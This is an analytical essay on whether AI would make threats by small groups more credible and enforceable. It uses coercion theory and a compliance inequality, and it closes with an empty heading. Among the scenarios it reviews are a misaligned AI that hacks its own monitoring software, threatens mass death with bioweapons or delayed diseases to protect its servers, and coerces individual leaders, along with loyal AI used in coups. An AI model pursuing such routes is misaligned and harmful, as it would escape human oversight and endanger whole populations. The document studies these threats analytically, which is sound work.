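# Would AI make threats by small groups more credible, scalable and enforceable?

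## What does a threat need in order to work?

Coercion means getting someone to act, or not to act, by threatening harm instead of imposing the result by force. States coerce one another with armies and sanctions, kidnappers coerce families, and tax offices coerce late payers. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and the concentration of power argue that advanced AI would let a handful of people coerce a whole country by threatening many targets at once and using machines to check who obeys. Sceptics answer that the targets can refuse or hit back.

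The answer matters because ruling by force takes so many people. An occupying power needs soldiers, factories to supply them, and time, and it depends throughout on people who may refuse to take part. A threat that works needs less of all of these, because the targets carry out the coercer's wishes themselves. A group that could reliably make such threats would escape one of the older limits on power, the need for willing helpers.

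### Coercion and brute force

The vocabulary for discussing threats comes largely from the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Brute force overcomes an opponent's strength, and it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion works only on someone who has something to lose and can choose to avoid losing it, but it can obtain things that force can't. Schelling remarks that by force alone we cannot even lead a horse to water; we have to drag it. Anything that requires the victim's own effort, such as a payment or an order passed down a chain of command, requires some inducement.

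For a threat to work, the victim must know what the coercer wants, and the pain must depend on what the victim does. People who expect to die either way have no reason to comply. In Schelling's account, coercion is possible when the target would be worse off suffering the pain the coercer can cause than doing what is demanded. The most successful threats are the ones nobody has to carry out. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, yet the threat of violence made the Danes submit.

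Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, divided coercion into deterrence, a threat meant to stop a target from acting, and compellence, a threat meant to make a target act or give something up. Someone who deters sets up the threat and waits, perhaps forever, for the opponent to make the first overt move. Someone who compels has to start something, set a deadline for the target to yield, and make clear how much yielding is enough, because "cooperate" is a more open-ended instruction than "do nothing". The coercer must also be able to bear the pressure for as long as the target takes to give way. A tripwire can threaten damage far out of proportion to what it protects, because if it works it never goes off. A man who threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is in a worse position, because nobody believes him until he has thrown it and done the damage.

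Demands that take time to fulfil are harder still. A coercer that wants tribute over several years, or wants an activity to stop permanently, needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat it can repeat, because one burst of pressure is not enough. Schelling cites Lord Portal's account of British aircraft bombing the villages of rebellious Arab tribesmen. The British demanded hostages as part of the terms, apparently in part so that they could enforce the settlement later without bombing again. A group that wanted to govern people by threats would always face this problem.

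### Punishment and denial

Threats also differ in what they do to the target. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Robert Pape separated punishment, which increases the harm or risk to a population, from denial, which uses military means to stop the target from getting what it is fighting for. (Pape writes "coercion" where Schelling writes "compellence".) *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a study of automated nuclear threats, puts the distinction more simply. Someone threatening punishment warns that an attack will bring pain in return, while someone threatening denial warns that the attack will fail.

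The difference matters because the AI scenarios rely mainly on punishment, which has a poor record. Pape examined thirty-three strategic air campaigns of the twentieth century and concluded that hurting civilians rarely produced concessions and that successful coercion worked by denial. Conventional bombs do limited damage compared with what a modern state can endure, and nationalism makes people willing to endure a great deal for territory. Pape makes an exception for nuclear weapons, since no state could hold out against them.

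It is uncertain how far this carries over to threats against individuals. Schelling observed that the same bombs can coerce at one level and merely obstruct at another. The air raids of 1940 were pure violence to Londoners, but to Churchill they were a cause of inefficiency, because people came late to work and a few casualties were not going to change government policy. An official who fears for a pension or a child may give way when a cabinet would not, and coercing the official does not necessarily coerce the cabinet.

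Looking back on the same research in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), Pape wrote that even successful coercion usually takes nearly as long as fighting to a finish and costs nearly as much. His judgement concerns wars between organised forces, where the target can resist for months, but anyone who expects a threat to replace an army still has to explain why their case would be different.

### Why compellence is harder

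Most scholars hold that compelling is harder than deterring. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects four explanations from the literature: (1) the coercer must move first, which makes the threat less believable; (2) giving in may invite the next demand; (3) compliance humiliates the target; and (4) people resist losing what they already have more strongly than they pursue gains. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a concession may leave the target materially weaker when the next demand comes.

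The statistics do not clearly show that compellence is harder than deterrence. Pape reports a 1986 study by Walter Petersen in which 24 percent of compellent threats succeeded, compared with 63 percent of deterrent ones. But the gap disappeared once Petersen controlled for what each side expected a war to cost, and Pape cautions that the two samples were not comparable. Another political scientist, David Baldwin, suspected that the whole difference came from a habit of labelling hard cases compellent and easy ones deterrent. Pape rejected this, arguing that changing the status quo is different from keeping it. But the parties may disagree about what the status quo is. American threats over Taiwan in the 1950s looked like deterrence to Washington and compellence to Beijing.

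Sechser counted a threat as compellent only if it demanded a physical change in the existing situation, and found 210 cases between the end of the First World War and 2001. Few of them included an explicit deadline, although Schelling had thought a deadline essential.

Later estimates of success are low, even for strong states. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) puts their success rate at about a third and attributes the failures to targets' fear that they will be punished even if they comply. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) finds a 30 percent success rate for nuclear compellence. *Standoffs*, a study of nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, covers more than 200 compellent threats and reports that nuclear-armed states did no better than others, even when they had nuclear superiority. These figures rest on different definitions, and Sechser's data leave out threats without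 an explicit demand, so quiet successes like the Danish case may go uncounted. Even so, the figures are strong evidence against the assumption that whoever can do the most harm gets their way.

### The compliance condition

Why would so much power to hurt achieve so little? Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, describe a rational target as asking two things: how likely the coercer is to carry out the threat if the target resists, and how likely it is to refrain from further demands if the target complies. The answer to the first is the threat's credibility. The answer to the second is assurance, the target's reason to believe that harm will not follow if it complies. A deliberately simple inequality combines them. The target complies when

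(q_r − q_c) × H > D

H is the harm the coercer threatens, and D is what the target would lose by meeting the demand. The chance that harm follows refusal is q_r, and the chance that it follows even after compliance is q_c. All four are the target's estimates, so q_r is low when the target doesn't believe the coercer, even if the coercer fully intends to strike. The inequality compares the target's expected loss from refusing, q_r × H, with its expected loss from complying, which is D plus q_c × H for harm that may come anyway, including harm from fresh demands.

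Suppose H is 100 and D is 20, in arbitrary units, with q_r at 0.5 and q_c at 0.1. The target loses 50 on average by refusing and 30 by complying. The left side of the inequality is 0.4 × 100 = 40, which exceeds 20, so the target complies. Now suppose the target trusts the coercer's restraint less, and q_c rises to 0.35. The left side falls to 15 and the target refuses, even though the threat is as believable as before and the harm just as bad. The two sides are equal when q_c is 0.3. If q_r and q_c are equal, complying doesn't reduce the risk of harm, so the left side is zero and the target has no reason to comply, however large H is.

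The size of the demand matters too. In the first version of the example, the coercer could raise D to just under 40 before the target refused. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser describes the same tradeoff between states, where a larger demand brings a greater risk of war.

Pape used a similar formula, R = B p(B) − C p(C), where R is the value of resisting, B is the benefits the target hopes to keep or gain by resisting, C is the costs of resisting, and p(B) and p(C) are the chances of each. The target concedes when R falls below zero. This condition is the same as the simpler inequality if the target trusts the coercer completely, so that q_c is zero, and is certain to keep what it is defending if it resists. Denial works by making the target less certain that it can keep what it is defending. In the simpler inequality, this means a smaller D, because the target loses little by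 giving up something it is about to lose anyway.

The values in the example are illustrations and do not imply that people decide by arithmetic. One can count humiliation and stubbornness as a higher D, but anger has no inherent numerical value.

Making a threat also burdens the coercer, in ways that depend on how the target responds. If the target refuses, the coercer must either accept the effort and losses of carrying out the threat or be seen to have bluffed. If the target complies, the coercer doesn't have to carry out the punishment but must monitor the target for as long as the demand lasts. The coercer may face retaliation in either case. Targets can often estimate these burdens, and a threat that would plainly ruin the coercer has a lower q_r. *Standoffs* explains the weak record of nuclear coercion this way, arguing that the coercer's survival is rarely at stake and that using the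 weapons would harm the coercer too much for the threat to be credible. Pape likewise expects would-be coercers to attempt coercion only if they can protect themselves against retaliation.

### Four claims in one

The claim that AI would strengthen a small group's threats is really several claims, and each concerns a different part of the inequality.

The group needs believed resolve, meaning that targets think it would carry out the harm, and proved capability, meaning that they think it could. Both raise q_r, and capability also sets H. Schelling illustrates this with a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who walks around London with explosives in his coat and a detonator in his hand. The police leave him alone. He explains that the means to kill don't protect him by themselves: "What is effective is the belief those people have in my will". In the novel, one person can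 hold off a police force this way, but he is only deterring the police from approaching him and demands nothing of London.

A group that wants to rule has to compel many people, so the number of targets also matters. A threat has to work on each target separately, and people differ in what they fear and what it would take to make them comply. Thirty people cannot study, warn and punish a million others by themselves.

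Finally, the coercer must be able to tell who has complied. Mistaking refusers for compliers lowers q_r because refusing becomes safer, while mistaking compliers for refusers raises q_c because complying gives less protection. Either error narrows the gap between q_r and q_c that the threat depends on. If mistaken identity explained the 0.35 in the example, better checking could make the target comply again without any change in the weapon.

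AI plays some part in all four in the scenarios. An earlier AI paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), warned that skills useful for cooperation are also useful for coercion, since understanding others exposes their vulnerabilities and being able to commit oneself makes both threats and promises credible. It also predicted that gains in coercive skill on both sides would tend to cancel out, so much depends on who has the better AI.

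A small group here means one person to a few dozen people who can act without many willing helpers. It might be a head of government's inner circle, the leaders of a company, or a faction outside both. No such group has yet coerced a state in the way the scenarios describe. The historical evidence comes from larger actors. Sechser's dataset includes only threats by one state against another, and the campaigns Pape studied needed whole air forces.

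## How is AI supposed to strengthen a small group's threats?

The most detailed descriptions of AI-backed coercion come mostly from writers studying other questions, such as how AI systems could escape human control or how a few people could seize a state by force.

### Threats made by an AI

The fullest account concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman how such systems could take over. Shulman assumed that the AIs had already hacked the computers they ran on, including the software people use to monitor and correct them. They would then have enormous intellectual resources but no physical force. A government that discovered the problem could destroy the giant server farms they ran on, which are few and easy to identify.

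AIs that went undetected could wait while people built robots and automated armies for them, and would never need to threaten anyone. Shulman discussed threats for takeovers that begin earlier, perhaps because the AIs risk discovery or because newer systems are about to replace them. Those AIs would need a way to hold off an attack until they could manage without human help.

Biological weapons could let an actor with great scientific skill but few factories threaten mass death, because they depend less on heavy equipment than nuclear weapons do. Shulman thought an AI that could kill most people could bargain on the level of a superpower, and he doubted that a government would still bomb its server farms. Patel suggested that a government might still bomb them rather than lose power for good. Shulman did not think the threat alone would be enough for a takeover, but he expected it to prevent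 many countermeasures.

In Schelling's terms this is deterrence. The government only has to leave some computers alone, but the AI would use the time to build machinery that could survive without people. A government that looked ahead would therefore set D, the loss from meeting the demand, much higher than it first appears. The AI could promise to treat people well afterwards, but Shulman admitted that humans would struggle to tell whether the promise was true, which makes q_c, the chance of harm after compliance, very hard to estimate.

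He then described a way to make mass harm selective, so that it falls only on those who refuse to comply. An AI could spread a disease that kills after a delay and give the cure only to people who surrender. Seeing others die, individuals or whole states might give themselves up.

With an ordinary threat, the coercer has to do something terrible after a refusal, and the target can doubt that it will. Here the harm is already on its way and the coercer has to act only to stop it, so q_r, the chance of harm after refusal, is close to 1. In the earlier example, with H at 100 and q_c at 0.1, raising q_r from 0.5 to 1 increases the left side of the inequality from 40 to 90, so the coercer could demand more than twice as much. But it would have to start the killing before anyone had complied, and its victims would have to believe that it would hand over the cure.

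Shulman next suggested that an AI could threaten leaders one at a time. An AI that had broken into enough communications would know a lot about individual politicians, including where they were. It could tell a leader to cooperate or die that day, and back this up with a demonstration. A leader who refused would bear all of the harm personally, while giving in would mostly harm the country. A threat too weak to coerce a state might therefore still work on its leader.

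### Offers, allies and surveillance

Shulman didn't expect threats to be enough on their own. Countries that had fallen behind in AI might give up a lot for the most advanced systems, and a rogue AI could offer them technology in exchange for server farms and workers. It could deliver some of the benefits immediately so that the country could check them. Each country would also know that another might take the deal if it refused.

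An offer lowers the net cost of complying. If the target expects a benefit B with probability p, the condition becomes

(q_r − q_c) × H > D − p × B

If D is 20 and the target thinks an offered benefit worth 15 is two-thirds likely to arrive, the right side falls to 10. If the offer is large enough, the right side becomes negative and the target complies without a threat.

Shulman's historical parallel was the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Very small bands of Spaniards with better weapons became a rallying point for groups that resented Aztec rule. Locals made up most of the force that overthrew the empire, and the Spanish gradually subjugated them too. The example supports the idea that a few people with a technological lead can win by mixing threats with offers. But the Spanish also depended on huge numbers of willing helpers, a limit that AI is supposed to remove. Shulman answered that AI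 would make each ally more effective, so the coercer would need fewer. He cited the American invasions of Iraq, where he put the casualty ratio at about 100 to 1 and attributed it partly to better-guided weapons.

Patel objected that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had outlasted American forces despite having much older weapons. Shulman replied that the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but that ethical, legal and reputational constraints kept them from stamping out violence person by person. He thought AI would be overwhelmingly strong at such person-by-person suppression. Billions of smartphones carry cameras and microphones, and AI could supply the labour to monitor everything they pick up. He mentioned a scenario in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in which people carry devices that can kill them by remote control. Shulman expected any rebellion to fail against a ruler willing to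 use such methods.

Surveillance comes last in this sequence, though. Shulman assumed that the government had already surrendered and that the AI controlled the skies. His argument explains how a victor might keep power, and applies much less to a group that has yet to win it.

### What carries over to people

Shulman extended the point about surveillance to human rulers, saying that rebellion would be just as hopeless if "human authorities" misused the same tools. Human groups could also use AI to threaten leaders, because such threats depend on spying and some means of killing, and neither has to belong to an AI with its own goals. Inducements may work better for people than for an AI, because a company that owns the best AI can sell access openly, under contract, to customers who already know the company.

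Of the threats a rogue AI could make, the threat of mass death carries over least well to a small group of people. Shulman argued that mutual destruction might deter a rogue AI less than it deters people. Training constantly creates and deletes copies of an AI, so an AI may not care whether any particular copy survives, provided that other copies remain along with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy. He called this equipment a very extreme technological demand. Human plotters have no spare copies, and they have families and presumably want a functioning country to rule. Targets would know this and would estimate a lower q_r, unless the group could show that it had protected itself.

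Human plotters also face a problem that Shulman's AIs don't have, because they need machines that will obey them.

### Replacing the helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report published by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, might get such machines. It starts from the observation that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to join a coup, officials can resign or leak, and workers can strike. If AI systems could do all of these people's work, a leader would no longer have to win anyone over.

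The report describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly insist on AI that obeys them personally, as a head of state might by citing the role of commander-in-chief. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him or her and have them build the same loyalty into each new generation, until armies and ministries were using them. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves, gaining skills in hacking, weapons design and political strategy that nobody else could match. All three require AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to depend on it.

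AI could give a small group enough labour to threaten many people at once. Davidson and his co-authors took a projection that the largest AI company would have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. They divided it by estimates of the human brain's computing power, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run the equivalent of between a million and ten billion people working around the clock. Even the low figure would give a small group one AI worker for each of a million targets.

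Governments could use this AI labour without breaking the law, at least at first. Davidson and colleagues point out that states often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. In one of their scenarios, a head of state uses AI to watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents. This is probably the most familiar kind of coercion in this report, since citizens already know that the state can prosecute them and mostly rely on it not having the staff to do so.

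In the best-known scenario, which is more violent, a company's AI takes over AI development, then other office work, then physical work, until it has replaced all the company's employees. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds vast numbers of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones to "neutralise" important military and government officials. The chief executive then becomes acting head of state, while thousands of drones patrol the capital and put down any opposition.

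The report contains little analysis of threats themselves, and most of this scenario is brute force. The drones remove the officials instead of coercing them, and only the patrols resemble a threat. The report's other scenarios are similar. In one, combat robots surround the White House. In another, officers hack the AI adviser that most soldiers consult and use it to falsely tell them that a coup has already succeeded.

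Threats do appear in a footnote about how small a successful coup can be. The report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and gives three examples of very small forces: 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Each group succeeded because the rest of the army stayed out. The report suggests several reasons why armies do this, including fear of bloodshed, confusion, inertia, apparent public support and "intimidation of key personnel".

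These figures show that a small force can be enough, but they give little evidence of how much threats contributed. The soldiers were also already part of the state, and coups are rare in mature democracies. Gabon is a particularly weak example. The plotters got past their own army, but French troops restored M'Ba to office within days. The report also misdates the coup, which took place in 1964, not 1963.

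Full automation with loyal machines would also make it easier to rule by threat, partly because the threats would have less to achieve. A ruler who needs people to work, pay taxes and pass on orders has to compel them. If machines do all of this, the ruler only has to deter people from getting in the way, and D is smaller for anyone who would have stayed at home anyway. The report touches on this when it says that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective.

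### The view from an AI company

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument about states in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He compares it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would happen if a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" controlled it. He says he is not suggesting that any of these dangers is certain, or even likely.

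Amodei argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that most people are only willing to be so inhumane. Autocracies that relied on AI would not have that limit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this central claim in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical review of Amodei's essay. Davidson et al. had already said much the same about coups, but Amodei applies it to everyday repression.

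Anthropic's CEO imagines millions or even billions of armed drones controlled by AI, in a passage quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). He worries that there would be too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports his March 2026 warning that such weapons could remove the judgement that human soldiers bring to a battlefield.

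Euronews (2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that a powerful AI could read billions of conversations and "detect pockets of disloyalty forming and stamp them out before they grow". Taken literally, this is prevention rather than coercion, because a person arrested before doing anything has had no chance to comply. It becomes a threat once people know about it and start to watch what they say, and even then it works only if the AI judges them correctly.

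Amodei worries most about the Chinese government, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then other autocracies with large data centres, and finally AI companies. Mowshowitz found it "curious" that the companies came last. The Decoder notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors. The order matters to the argument because a government already has police, courts and prisons, so its inner circle can make believable threats today. AI would make that inner circle less dependent on the people who staff those institutions. A company's leaders would first have to acquire the means of coercion.

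### Three routes and many steps

Jake Steckler, who once commanded a company of American attack helicopters and drones, doubts that any of this is likely to end in a takeover. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, is writing about rogue AI and names Shulman among the people he disagrees with. He sees three ways in which an AI could defeat a country's armed forces, alone or in combination:

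- It could take control of existing weapons, most likely drones and other systems that the military had already handed over to AI.
- It could build its own weapons, using automated factories or people it had persuaded to help.
- It could persuade the military not to fight, by threatening, extorting or coaxing leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, or by controlling something so dangerous that nobody would risk a fight.

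Only the last of these is coercion, and it also depends on subordinates obeying the order to stand down. An army is therefore useful to someone who has frightened its commanders only if its soldiers obey orders rather than think for themselves.

Steckler accepts that any single obstacle could be overcome, but he argues that the worst scenarios are improbable because a takeover needs many unlikely things to happen together. To take arbitrary figures, a plan with five independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of working, would succeed about 17 percent of the time.

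This is a fair criticism of any detailed story, but multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give an estimate that is too low, for two reasons. First, an AI good enough to break into a government's communications is probably also good at planning and persuasion, so success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Second, only one of the three routes has to work. If each had an independent 10 percent chance, at least one would work about 27 percent of the time.

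Threats also avoid some of the obstacles raised by Steckler, who notes that the military is reluctant to hand control to AI and that most of its equipment is offline and needs people to operate it. A coercer who can frighten the commanders doesn't have to hack that equipment. Steckler also makes it a precondition that the AI wants power, but if the coercer is human, people's ambitions matter instead. A head of government already has lawful command of the arsenal. But a threat also needs several conditions to hold at once, including that the target believes the coercer will carry it out and that the coercer can reliably check whether the target has complied.

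The table shows which part of the condition (q_r − q_c) × H > D each argument would change if it were right.

| Argument | Source | Effect on the condition |
|---|---|---|
| A threat of mass death protects the servers | Shulman, in Patel | Raises H |
| Harm spares those who surrender | Shulman, in Patel | Raises q_r and lowers q_c |
| Threats single out individual leaders | Shulman, in Patel | Raise H for the person deciding, who bears little of D |
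| Offers accompany threats | Shulman, in Patel | Lower the net cost of complying, D − p × B |
| AI watches everyone | Shulman, in Patel; Amodei | Raises q_r, and lowers q_c if it is accurate |
| Loyal AI replaces willing helpers | Davidson and colleagues | Raises q_r, because nobody can refuse the order to strike; lowers D if people need only stay out of the way |
| A few people control a drone army | Amodei | Raises H and q_r |
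| Leaders order the military to stand down | Steckler | Applies the condition to a few commanders instead of a whole army |

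## Can automation convince a target that a threat will be carried out?

Once a target has refused, punishing it usually won't get the coercer what it wanted. A faction that hoped to run the country, for instance, would probably rather drop a threat of mass harm than carry it out. Targets can work this out in advance, so q_r, the chance of harm after refusal, starts low.

Punishing a refusal can still make sense if other targets are watching and the coercer wants them to believe its next threat, but not if the punishment would also ruin the coercer.

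### Tying one's own hands

Schelling argued that a coercer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, which scholars call tying one's hands. The usual example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Both would rather swerve than crash, so neither has much reason to believe the other's promise to drive straight on. But if one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to. An army that burns the bridge behind it similarly cuts off its own retreat. Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that the idea appealed to Americans after 1945 because the United States had made security commitments around the world and needed rivals to believe that it would fight for them.

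In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can show resolve. They tie their hands when they ensure that backing down later would hurt them, for example by making a threat in public so that voters will punish a retreat. They sink costs when they pay in advance, for example by mobilising troops.

Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, explain why a target might take such signals seriously when it would ignore mere words. Every state would like its threats to work, including a state that would never carry them out, so targets expect bluffs. In their notation, a challenger is willing to fight if

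p × v − c > 0

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of what it wants, and c is what the war would cost it. Suppose p is 0.8, v is 50 and c is 60. Fighting is worth −20 and backing down is worth 0, so the challenger would back down. If a public promise adds a penalty of 25 for backing down, fighting becomes the better choice and the threat is real. A sunk cost doesn't change this comparison, because the challenger has paid it either way. It works as evidence, since a bluffer would have been less willing to pay.

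Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study of automated nuclear threats, retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, and the other may give in to end the danger. This threat is easier to believe because the climber only has to risk disaster.

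All these methods leave a decision to a person. A leader can break a public promise and accept the penalty, and an officer authorized to launch a missile can decline to do so. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a machine could commit a leader to a threat more completely. It will launch when its sensors report the trigger, whatever the consequences, unless its designers program it to weigh them. They quote Reiter's observation that a computer is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

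### Dead Hand

The closest real example is a Soviet system called Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand. Once activated, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. According to most of the accounts summarised by Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, it would also have fired rockets that transmitted the launch order to commanders elsewhere. The accounts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

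Dead Hand is a weak precedent for an automated threat. It still relied on a person to launch the missiles after the sensors detected an attack, and that person could have refused. It also addressed a different doubt. An enemy planning a surprise attack had little reason to doubt that Soviet leaders would want to retaliate, but might have hoped to kill them before they could give the order. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the system fundamentally defensive. A coercer who wants to seize something has the harder task of convincing the target that anyone would choose to start a catastrophe over it.

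The Soviet Union also benefited from having human operators. In September 1983, its early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. A launcher connected directly to that warning system would probably have fired.

### Testing an automated threat

No state is known to have used an automated launch system to make demands, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain is bound to help defend as a fellow member of NATO. Vladimir Putin, still Russia's leader, threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

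Participants read one or both of two versions of this threat. In one, people keep control of the weapons, while in the other, Russian AI will launch them automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the system is switched on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, which measures the threat's credibility. They also said how far they would support British forces in crossing it, which measures the threat's effectiveness.

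The first study, in September 2023, used 800 members of the British public, about 400 for each version. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the red line (20 percent, compared with 10.9 percent). Even so, between 42 and 47 percent of participants supported crossing it.

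The first study had told participants that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A real system might well include an override, so Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the second study, which surveyed about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024. Participants again found the automated threat more credible. Its effect on support for crossing the line was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

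The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) with the same wording as the second. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. But they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases.

| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 members of the public | Study 2: about 1,060 members of the public | Study 3: 117 MPs |
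|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Schwartz and Horowitz describe this evidence as "somewhat inconsistent". The MPs' answers are the hardest to explain, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think an attack more likely. One suggestion is that they were less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Another is that they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. The compliance condition can't represent the first explanation, because it uses only average chances.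 The second would lower D, the loss from meeting the demand. The experiment tested neither explanation, and both differ from the effect that hand-tying predicts, a higher q_r.

Automating the threat also affected MPs less than making it explicit did. Schwartz and Horowitz report that participants first read a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention using nuclear weapons. Making the nuclear threat explicit moved the MPs' average answer 0.39 points towards backing down on a seven-point scale. Automating it added another 0.18 points. A coercer could therefore get most of the combined effect by making the threat explicit, without automating it.

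Fear of accidents can also weaken a threat by making compliance seem less safe. In the first study, automation increased the estimated chance that Russia would launch by mistake, even if NATO stayed behind the line, by more than 13 points. This is part of q_c, the chance of harm after compliance. Compliance depends on the gap between q_r and q_c, and since q_r rose by 12.3 points, the gap did not grow. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could help the coercer by encouraging the target to back down. That makes sense if backing down gets the system switched off. If the system stays on, the target faces the risk of an accident whatever it does. Participants in the first study nevertheless became more reluctant to cross the line, so they may not have weighed the two risks this way.

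Schwartz and Horowitz also expected automated threats to provoke a backlash, increasing support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. Their first study found no significant difference in backlash between automated and ordinary nuclear threats, perhaps because any nuclear threat alarms people so much that automation adds little. In their later article, they call the overall effects "meaningful but modest" and note that large percentages of MPs and the public did not change their views.

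### The hidden off switch

The experiments concerned a state with a known nuclear arsenal, and participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A small group could not count on either advantage. It would have to prove that its weapon exists, that its software is running and will act as described, and that nobody has kept a secret way to stop it.

The last of these may be the hardest to show. In the game of chicken, one driver can see the other throw out the steering wheel, but a target cannot see that a program has no off switch. The group could publish its code, but the target would not know whether the group was actually running that code or would change it the next day. Schwartz and Horowitz think that states are very unlikely to share such code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, states also have a reason to claim to have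 systems that they don't.

The target has good reason to suspect an off switch, because the group would want one. The group would usually prefer not to fire if the target refused its demands, and it would need to stop the launch if a sensor failed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a coercer could make its claim more believable with a test or demonstration, public statements that put its reputation at stake, or private messages to the target. But a test that shows the system fires when triggered doesn't show that its owners were unable to stop it.

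The loyal machines in Davidson and colleagues' coup scenarios pose the same problem, because a machine that obeys its owners completely will also obey an order to stand down. To make its threat binding, the group would need a machine that ignores that order, and would have to trust that machine with the group's survival.

Schwartz and Horowitz answer that a target doesn't have to be certain. It may back down if it sees a reasonable chance that the system is real. Let s be the target's estimate of the chance that a working system exists and that nobody can stop it. Suppose such a system would carry out the threat with probability 0.95, while people left to decide for themselves would do so with probability 0.2. Then

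q_r = 0.95 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

If H, the threatened harm, is 100, D is 20 and q_c is 0.1, the target complies once q_r exceeds 0.3, which requires s to be only a little over 13 percent. If D is 60, q_r must exceed 0.7, and s must be about two-thirds. The numbers are invented, but they show that a machine the target doubts can support a small demand much more easily than a large one, and a demand that a government surrender power is very large.

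The risk of accidents raises the threshold further. Suppose the chance of harm after compliance is 0.3 with the automated system and 0.1 without it. For the demand of 20, s now has to exceed about 18 percent instead of 13 percent.

A mistaken launch would also be disastrous for the group, because it would invite retaliation and show every other target that obedience offers no protection. Horowitz notes that designers would have to train early-warning AI on simulated data, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. An adversary might also hack the system or feed it false signals. For such reasons, Horowitz expects most armed forces to want full control over weapons of mass destruction, and most leaders to avoid limiting their own options.

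Some people might accept the risk of giving up control. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim of automation would be more believable from leaders who are losing a war and need to gamble, or from autocrats known to distrust their own armed forces. Coup plotters may resemble both, since they could face prison or death if they fail and may have few soldiers they can rely on. A target might therefore believe that plotters had given up control, even if it would not believe this of a secure government.

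### Fewer people who can refuse

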